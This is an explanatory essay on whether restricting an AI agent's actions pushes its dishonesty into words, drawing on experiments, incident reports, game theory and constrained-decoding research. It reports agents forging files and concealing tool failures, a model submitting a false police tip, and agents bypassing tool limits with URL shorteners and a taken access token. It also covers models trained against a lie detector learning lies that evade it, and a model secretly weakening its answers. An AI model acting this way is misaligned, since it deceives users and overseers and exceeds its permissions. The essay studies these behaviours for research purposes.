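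Other agents deceived through their actions. When they couldn't download a file, they often wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real. They did this without disclosing it in 22% of the tasks that lacked a download tool and 45% of those where the file didn't exist. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest. A shield could block many of these forgeries with a rule against saving a file under the requested name unless a download has succeeded, but it wouldn't stop an agent from skipping the file and making up an answer.

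Many of the tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. This restricts words the way an action mask restricts actions. If the only permitted answers are A, B, C and D, an agent that couldn't open the file can't say so without breaking the format, and any permitted answer implies that it read the file. Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three of the models that had concealed most, and the average concealment rate fell from 90% to 57.5%. In a separate test on the same three models, they told the agents not to guess or simulate and to report anything that went wrong, and concealment fell from about 75% to 35%.

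Both changes made honesty easier and had large effects, so much of the deception came from the task's design. The remaining 35% is harder to excuse, because those agents had clear instructions to report problems. They were 2025 models, and newer ones can do much better, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's test with a broken search tool.

Like the bank experiment, these tasks blocked legitimate actions instead of dishonest ones. They also had no comparison group with working tools, though agents in such a group would have had no tool failure to hide.

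### A manager's words and a manager's money

An agent can also act in ways that its words don't reveal, without saying anything false. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, played every role. A founder set the competitive pressure, and a manager reviewed two traders. In one version, the manager also divided 2 units of capital between the traders.

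When the founder attached consequences to poor performance, the manager divided the money less equally, and the average gap between the traders rose from 0.55 to 0.85 units. The manager rarely put this pressure into words. Only 0.3% of its messages contained an explicit threat to take away capital, compared with 32% of the founder's private statements, so checking the manager's reviews for threats would have missed most of what was happening to the traders' budgets.

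The increase depends heavily on one of the five pressure levels, where the gap reached 1.09. Without that level, the difference falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and is barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers also detected threats using a list of phrases that they had not checked against human judgement, and they noticed three threats of dismissal that the list missed.

The reviews did not generally contradict what the manager did. About a fifth of them contained clear praise or criticism and came with a change in the trader's capital. In 32% of these, praise came with a cut or criticism with an increase, less often than the 43% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the risk as understatement rather than deception.

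The other version of the firm comes closer to testing whether restricting actions changes what an agent says. In that version, a fixed rule determined the traders' budgets, and the manager could only write reviews. If the manager made up for its lack of power over money with words, threats should have been more common, but the rate was again 0.3%. This is weak evidence against the critics' theory, because a threat isn't a lie and the phrase list was crude.

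The false reports don't support the theory either. The traders misstated their positions in 23 of 1,200 decisions when a false report couldn't affect their budgets, and in 4 of 1,200 when it could. The numbers are small, and some of these reports may have been mistakes.

### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it shouldn't have. The model had been asked to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and it came across a page about the murder with a form for tips.

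Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Police found the tip in the site's records after Anthropic told them about it in October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

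Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A shield that enforced these rules exactly would probably have allowed the tip, because the action was permitted and the problem was in the text. Claude seems to have followed the rule about personal data when it left the name blank.

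It is less clear whether the tip was a lie. Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, the tip was false but not a lie, because a lie requires an intention to mislead. The difference hardly matters to the police, and a rule against false statements would cover both cases. But no one could have checked this sentence against a record, because it claimed a private memory. The practical remedy is to restrict the action further, by banning submissions to police websites or requiring a person to approve each form.

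The tip doesn't show dishonesty moving from actions into words, since nothing had stopped Claude from completing its task. Other cases in the report come closer, but in them the model mostly found another action. Anthropic says most of the behaviour was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, Claude used web-address shorteners to get past the limits of a page-fetching tool. In another case, it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. An agent that meets a restriction may therefore look for an action that nobody thought to forbid before it resorts to words.

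### Training against a lie detector

Developers can also restrict words directly, by penalising lies they detect during training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that this can either eliminate the dishonesty or shift it to lies that the detector misses.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant's notes record that the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

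The set-up imitates a company that can't afford to check everything carefully. Expert reviewers, who recognise lies, label 5% of the data, and the researchers use these labels to train a probe on the model's activations. Cheaper reviewers label the rest with the probe's help, and they prefer deceptive answers unless the probe flags them. In effect, a truthful answer earns 1 point, a lie that the probe misses earns 2, and a lie that it catches earns −1. The researchers simulate the reviewers with a formula and train versions of Llama on the resulting preferences.

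If the probe catches a share r of all lies, a lie picked at random earns on average:

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for telling the truth only if r, the share of lies the probe catches, is below one third. A probe that catches half of all lies should therefore deter a model that can't tell which lies will get through. But a model that learns to tell can earn 2 points every time by using only the lies the probe will miss, and the probe's average catch rate then no longer deters it.

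The training algorithm largely determined how well the model learned this. Group relative policy optimisation scores several of the model's own answers to each question, so the model can explore and discover which lies succeed. When the probe's recall was below about 75%, models trained this way gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. With direct preference optimisation, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and never tries out its own. These models deceived less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall. Three of the trained models illustrate the difference:

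| Training method | Recall of the probe | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group relative policy optimisation | 57% | 93% |
| Group relative policy optimisation | 95% | 8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 82% | 15% |

The outcome also depended on regularisation, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. For each answer, the algorithm maximises:

R − β × KL

R is the reward, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier version, and the weight β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. When the probe's recall was around 70%, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. At the lowest β, the model always opened with the label "Responding with caution" and the words "Initial reports suggest", apparently because this wording made the probe miss the lies.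 When recall was around 90%, β made much less difference.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90%, little exploration during training, strong regularisation and a separate detector that is not used in training. The recall target may be hard to meet. The best-known deception probe had a corrected recall of 73.2%, though on a different kind of test, and exploration produced mostly dishonest models when recall was in that range. Strong regularisation may also be impractical, since developers of reasoning models have been using ever smaller values of β.

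The experiment used one dataset and small models (8 billion parameters or fewer) that already had some honesty training. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if the notes contradicted it, so they would have counted a model that switched to misleading but true statements as honest. Even so, this is better evidence of displacement than the bank experiment, because the researchers targeted dishonesty itself and could measure what form it took afterward.

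### A truthful way out

Supporters of restriction reply that the bank's agent had impossible rules. It had to help the customer but couldn't, and it wasn't allowed to explain why. Many human employees in that position would blame the computer too. These supporters would add an honest reply to the rules. Just as a mask must leave at least one permitted action, an agent that talks to people needs a true statement it is allowed to make, such as "I cannot do this, and here is why".

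The bank experiment partly supports this reply, since the agent fabricated nothing at levels 0 to 3, where every honest answer was still available. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested agents from other parts of the bank, and at level 5, four of the five kinds of agent fabricated excuses. The paper reports that the exception was the compliance officer, whose formal manner left room for replies like "I am not authorised to comment". But the paper's appendix quotes an invented excuse from a compliance agent at the same level.

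Giving an agent an honest alternative can also make it more useful. Agents completed more tasks when a tool-call shield's refusals included the rule behind them and a hint than when the refusals included no reason.

In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 sometimes gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to switch flagged requests visibly to an older model and to give developers who use Claude through its API a reason for each refusal. This change ended the concealment but kept the restriction. Anthropic had designed the concealment itself, so training the model to be more honest would not have removed it.

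A person who collects enough reasons for refusals can work out the rules and look for gaps. A bank, for example, might not want to explain exactly which signs of fraud caused it to freeze an account. An agent can still refuse honestly by saying "I can't help with this, and I'm not allowed to say why" instead of inventing a fault. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest training models on replies of this kind. They also suggest checking before each reply whether the agent can satisfy all its rules at once, and handing the conversation to a person if it can't.

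The software that blocks an action could also write the refusal and state which rule applied. The customer would then receive an accurate reason even if the agent were inclined to make one up. The agent could still add a false explanation of its own, so the operator would need to show the two separately.

Agents don't always reply honestly when they are allowed to. In the Trilemma experiment, agents could openly decline to give a reason, but most of them deceived their colleagues anyway. The agents with broken tools still concealed about a third of their failures after researchers told them to report problems. Honest refusals also have to be acceptable to the operator, because an agent has a reason to avoid refusing if its training or performance targets penalize every refusal.

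### An experiment to separate the explanations

To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to remove an action that is actually dishonest. For example, a customer-service agent might be able to mark a refund as sent without sending it. The payment log shows whether the refund was sent, so a mask can block the agent from marking it as sent when it wasn't and still allow the mark when it was. In some conversations the payment system would be down, so the agent would have a failure it could hide.

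The researchers would independently vary whether the mask is on and whether the agent may tell customers that it can't help and why. The four resulting groups would have the same tasks and models, with no hints about excuses. A judge who doesn't know which group a conversation came from would compare the agent's statements with the log. The judge should also look for true but misleading statements, because an agent that avoids checkable falsehoods may use those instead.

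The mask could easily reduce false statements, since an agent that falsely marks a refund as sent will usually tell the customer the same thing. If the mask increased false statements only where the rules forbade honest refusals, supporters of restriction would be right to blame those rules. If it increased them even where the agent was free to explain itself, that would mean restricting actions does push dishonesty into words.

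Such an experiment is affordable but needs far more conversations than the bank study had. Researchers would need about 435 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false statements from 5% to 10% of conversations. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several current models, because the rates in the broken-tool tasks differed so much between models.

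## What removing options costs, and when it pays

A mask can stop every dishonest action, without making the agent's language any more dishonest, and still not be worth using because it makes the agent much worse at its task. How much worse depends on which options the mask removes and how other people respond.

### When nothing else changes

Let Π be the set of policies open to an agent, and Π′ the set that remains after a mask deletes some actions. Every policy in Π′ is also in Π, so the best policy in Π′ can't beat the best one in Π:

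max J(π) over Π′ ≤ max J(π) over Π

J(π) is again the expected total reward. The two sides are equal if at least one best policy never uses a deleted action. For example, a commuter has three roads to work, which take 20, 25 and 40 minutes. The commuter loses nothing if the slowest road closes, but loses 5 minutes a day if the fastest one does.

Politowicz and colleagues speed up training by deleting actions that can't lead to the best possible return, which they call non-permissible, because the agent would only waste time on them. The dishonest actions that worry developers are rarely non-permissible, since training is unlikely to produce lies that earn no reward. In the war game, for example, banning bluffing reduced the signaller's return by 0.1 per game.

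The rule compares the best possible policies, which training may not find. An agent with fewer options can therefore earn more because it has less to search, as some of the shielded robots did. The rule also assumes that everyone else behaves as before. That is often false when the deleted actions are deceptive, because people respond differently to a player who can't bluff or a seller who can't lie.

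### Bluffing in three-card poker

Kuhn poker is simple enough that we can calculate exactly what a bluff is worth. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in an ante of 1 and receive one card. The first player either checks, which means passing without betting, or bets 1. After a bet, the second player either calls by adding 1 or folds and loses the ante. After a check, the second player either checks or bets 1, and if they bet, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Betting with the jack is a bluff, because the jack can win only if the other player folds.

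When both sides play as well as possible, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of an ante per hand. Forbidding the first player to bluff doesn't change this, because one of their best strategies is to check with every card, then call a bet with the king, fold the jack, and call with the queen one time in three.

This strategy loses at most 1/18 per deal on average. The bound comes from adding up the second player's best results over the six possible deals. With a king, the second player wins 1 against a jack and an average of 4/3 against a queen. With a queen, the second player breaks even by checking. With a jack, the second player loses a total of 2 over the two deals, whether betting or checking. The sum is 1 + 4/3 − 2 = 1/3, and dividing by six deals gives 1/18.

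Now suppose the rules instead forbid the second player to bet the jack after a check. The first player can take advantage with the following strategy:

- With the king, always bet.
- With the queen, check, and fold if the second player bets.
- With the jack, bet one time in three. Otherwise check, and fold to a bet.

The table shows the first player's average result in each deal, assuming the second player calls a bet with the king and folds the jack. Any other response would only help the first player.

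| First player's card | Second player's card | If the second player folds the queen to a bet | If the second player calls with the queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | +1 | +2 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | King | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Jack | Queen | −1/3 | −4/3 |
| **Total** | | **+1/3** | **+1/3** |

Either way, the first player wins at least 1/18 per hand. The second player can limit the first to 1/18. To do so, the second player always calls a bet with the king, calls one time in three with the queen, and folds the jack. After a check, the second player bets only with the king. Against this strategy, the first player earns at most 7/3 over the two deals with the king, at most 0 over the two with the queen, and −2 over the two with the jack, whether betting or checking. The total over the six deals is again 1/3, or 1/18 per hand.

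The ban therefore moves the second player from an average gain of 1/18 of an ante per hand to an average loss of 1/18, a drop of 1/9. The whole difference comes from hands in which the first player holds the queen. In the unrestricted game, the second player bets the jack one time in three after a check, so a first player with the queen can't tell whether a bet means a king or a jack. Whether they call or fold, they lose a total of 2/3 of an ante over the two possible deals. Under the ban, a bet can only mean a king, so the first player folds to it and breaks even over the two deals.

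The second player's honest bet also loses its value. If the second player bets with a king after a check, they now win only the ante, which they would have won by checking. So they would lose no more from being forbidden to bet at all after a check than from being forbidden to bluff.

The ban would have cost the second player nothing against an opponent who didn't adapt. If the first player kept checking every hand and calling with the queen one time in three, the second player's jack would lose a total of 2 over its two deals with or without the bluff. A developer who tested the restricted program against opponents still using their old strategy could conclude that honesty costs nothing, and then see the program lose money once opponents noticed the change.

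Adaptation can't turn this loss into a gain, because poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. In such a game, removing some of a player's strategies never raises the payoff that player can guarantee. A restriction can benefit the player it binds only if both sides can gain from trusting each other.

### A seller who can't lie

Suppose a seller knows whether a product is good or bad, but the buyer doesn't. At the going price, the buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, while the seller earns 1 from any sale.

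If 40% of products are good and the seller can lie, every seller will say "it's good", so the buyer learns nothing from the statement. The buyer's expected gain is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so the buyer refuses. Nothing sells, and sellers with good products can't change that.

If false claims are impossible, only a seller with a good product can say "it's good". The buyer believes the claim and buys, so the seller earns 0.4 on average. Here the seller gains from the restriction even though it only removes an option.

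When the product is good 60% of the time, the buyer expects to gain 0.2 by buying blindly, so a seller who can lie always makes the sale and earns 1. A seller who can't lie earns only 0.6 on average.

| Share of good products | Can the seller lie? | Seller's average | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | No | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 1 | 0.2 |
| 60% | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |

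The seller benefits from the restriction when buyers would otherwise be too suspicious to buy, which in this example happens when fewer than half of the products are good. When more than half are good, the seller already profits from the buyers' trust, and the restriction transfers some of that profit to the buyers.

The buyer also has to know about the restriction. If the seller secretly became unable to lie, buyers in the 40% market would still refuse, and the seller would have given up an option without gaining anything. Similarly, masking a company's false claims about refunds won't reassure suspicious customers unless they know the mask exists and have some reason to believe it works.

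Binding contracts in Diplomacy helped the players who signed them because each could count on the other's help. But when contracts were not binding, agents that kept them lost to agents that broke them.

### Cheap talk and checkable claims

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and can't be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studied a sender who knows something that a receiver needs for a decision, when the two want somewhat different outcomes. It showed that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) later corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

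Suppose an adviser knows what share of a client's savings should go into a fund, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely to be right. The adviser earns a commission and would like the client to invest 10 percentage points more than the right share. The client can't rely on exact figures from the adviser, because if the client believed them, the adviser would add 10 points, and once the client learned to subtract 10, the adviser would add more.

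A vaguer message can work, such as whether the right share is above or below 30%. The client then invests the middle of the range, 15% or 65%. If the right share is exactly 30%, the adviser would like the client to invest 40%, which is halfway between the two, and so has no preference between the messages. The adviser prefers the 15% investment if the right share is below 30%, and the 65% investment if it is above. The adviser therefore has no reason to lie, but the client learns very little.

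This adviser would also gain from being unable to make false statements, because the client could then believe an exact figure. The client's investment would still be 10 points away from the one the adviser wants, but the client would no longer make the large errors that result from the vague message. If each side's loss is the square of the distance from the investment it wants, the adviser's average loss would be about a quarter of what it is with the vague message.

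*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines what sellers reveal when they can stay silent or be vague but can't say anything false. If a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, a seller who says "there are at least six apples" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. Buyers assume the worst that a statement allows, so if the seller says nothing, they assume the box is empty. Grossman shows that the seller then does best by disclosing everything, even with no competitors.

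Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the hidden facts are very bad, so the salesman reveals all the facts.

If this always happened, a ban on false statements would be enough to stop people from misleading each other with true ones. John would have noticed that Mary didn't answer his question about Valentino and drawn the right conclusion. But the argument depends on the listener knowing what information the speaker has, noticing what is missing and assuming the worst. In the 60% market, a buyer who reads nothing into silence will keep buying from silent sellers, so sellers with bad products can stay quiet and sell as many as they did by lying.

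The speaker's claims must also be checkable. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is hard to test. Where a direct check is too expensive, a warranty can take its place. A car buyer can't inspect how well the car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns reveals that they are likely.

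*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes most theory of direct communication as assuming that lies are either free or impossible. A penalty for lying falls between the two. In the product market, a reliable penalty greater than the 1 that the seller earns from a sale would have the same effect as making lies impossible.

### Masking a sentence word by word

Language models are already often restricted to a fixed output format that other programs can use, such as JSON, which stores information in labelled fields. A grammar defines which strings are valid, and a mask removes any token that would make a valid string impossible. This method, called constrained decoding, is probably the best-studied example of how a mask affects a model that writes text.

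The mask rescales the remaining probabilities at every step, which can distort the finished text even though each step looks harmless. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. A model that assigns every string equal probability should produce each of these 17 valid strings with probability 1/17. But both 0 and 1 are valid first digits, so the mask leaves each with probability 1/2. After a 0, the mask allows only zeros, so 00000 appears half the time.

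The same thing could happen with a mask against a false claim. Suppose an assistant starts half its replies with "I'm sorry" and the other half with "Your refund". Nine in ten of the second group continue with "has been issued", which is false, and the rest with "is delayed by the bank". A mask that blocks the false claim only when the model reaches it turns every reply in the second group into the one about the bank, which then makes up 50% of all replies. If the model had instead discarded each false reply and started again, that share would have been 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the claim about the bank is also false, the mask has replaced one false claim with another that originally appeared in only 5% of replies.

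*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves the general point that masking token by token doesn't sample from the model's own distribution over valid outputs. The ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model will finish with a valid string after choosing it. Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate that chance from information the grammar software already tracks. On average, their method came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than plain masking, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. An older method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

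In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability that the model gives to valid tokens. If the model was very likely to write a valid token anyway, α is close to 1 and the mask changes almost nothing. If valid tokens had a total probability of only 1%, the distortion is log 100, or about 4.6. The distortions from each step add up over the text.

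In one example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put only the final answer in a JSON field. The model is more likely to start with ordinary words than with a curly bracket. When forced to use the format, it answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it writes an unconstrained draft before filling in the field, it correctly answers 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

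### The argument over lost accuracy

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, started most of this debate by reporting that fixed formats make models reason worse. On school-level maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75% when it answered in ordinary text and 49% when told to use a JSON layout. Fixed formats did better on classification. JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy in choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because it kept the model to the permitted answers.

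Some of the losses came from the order of the output fields. In a task of joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so the model had to commit to an answer before doing any reasoning.

In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt objects that Tam and colleagues gave the model different prompts for free and structured answers. One structured prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks with better prompts, and structured output came out slightly ahead on each (78% to 77%, 77% to 73% and 44% to 41%). The largest lead, 4 points on the task with four names, amounts to six questions out of 150. Kurt works for .txt, which sells software for structured output, and so has a commercial interest in the question.

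Kurt also found that the free-text score depended heavily on how the researchers extracted the answers. On the same recorded replies, accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with a second language model, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems in four formats. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with free text.

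| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

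Asking for a format lowered the scores of the six open-weight models at the top by about 4 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Most of the loss came from the instructions, so perfectly correcting the mask's distortion would recover only a small part of it. The three newest closed models lost nothing when asked for a format.

The mask can still hurt performance, though. GPT-5.4 nano did well with enforced JSON, but its score on maths problems fell by 59 points with enforced XML, another labelled format. Instead of calculating, it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output focused on JSON.

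Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that a suitable mask does no harm at all. Let Y\* be the correct answer, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step on the way to it. The mask divides by each of these in turn:

P_masked(Y\*) = P(Y\*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z is greater than 1, so the mask can't make the correct answer less likely. This holds if the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer.

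This is compatible with the distortion in the binary example. If the right string is 10000, the mask does no harm, since the string's probability is 1/32 with or without it. But the mask gives all the probability of the invalid strings to 00000, whereas a fair redistribution would have raised 10000 to 1/17.

In tests on ten models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4 points, came from masks built from knowledge about the answer, such as that it must have exactly eight letters. Restricting the reasoning itself was riskier. Making a model begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition maths by 6.6 points.

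Scoring probably explains part of the remaining disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if it wasn't in the required format, so a mask could raise scores just by fixing the format. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted replies, which left a mask less to improve.

By late 2026, the evidence is fairly strong that a format mask does little harm to a capable model's performance if the model can reason freely first. Small models have more trouble. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid layout can lead models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to give wrong answers in a valid format. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points from training models to work within a grammar, without extra computation when the models are used. Neither paper tested the largest models.

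The results carry over to honesty only if the mask permits the honest answer. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues depends on this condition, which the multiple-choice tasks with broken tools didn't meet. Adding the option "I could not read the file" would fix that with almost no downside.

### Costs in different units

The losses from restricting an agent are measured in different units. An agent banned from bluffing in Kuhn poker loses 1/9 of an ante per hand, and the agents in the MACHIAVELLI games lost points when they deceived less. Part of that lost reward came from deceiving somebody. Whether to regret losing it depends on the setting, since poker players have agreed to face bluffs but customers haven't agreed to be lied to about refunds.

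Refusals mostly affect people who did nothing wrong. Each person a filter wrongly blocks loses the whole answer, but if the filter blocks only 0.05% of traffic, these losses hardly affect an operator's averages and may not show up in the average reward at all.

Compute is easier to measure than the other drawbacks, and developers can often use more of it to reduce them. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer roughly doubles the number of tokens. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and made it worse in 2. Letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to its final answer takes less compute. This added fewer than 15 tokens in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

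Lost expressiveness is the hardest to measure, because a benchmark records only the answers its format allows. A customer-service agent limited to ten approved sentences might score perfectly on the ten situations the sentences cover. In an eleventh situation, it would have to pick the closest sentence, which could be false. More compute wouldn't help, because the list doesn't contain the sentence it needs.

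Combining these drawbacks into a single score would require weights, such as how many wrongly refused customers are worth one prevented lie. A bank and a games company would choose very different weights, and changing them could change whether the same mask seems worthwhile. An operator can instead set a separate limit for each drawback, for instance at most one wrongful refusal in 2,000 requests and at most a 25% increase in response time, and then choose the restriction that prevents the most deception within those limits.
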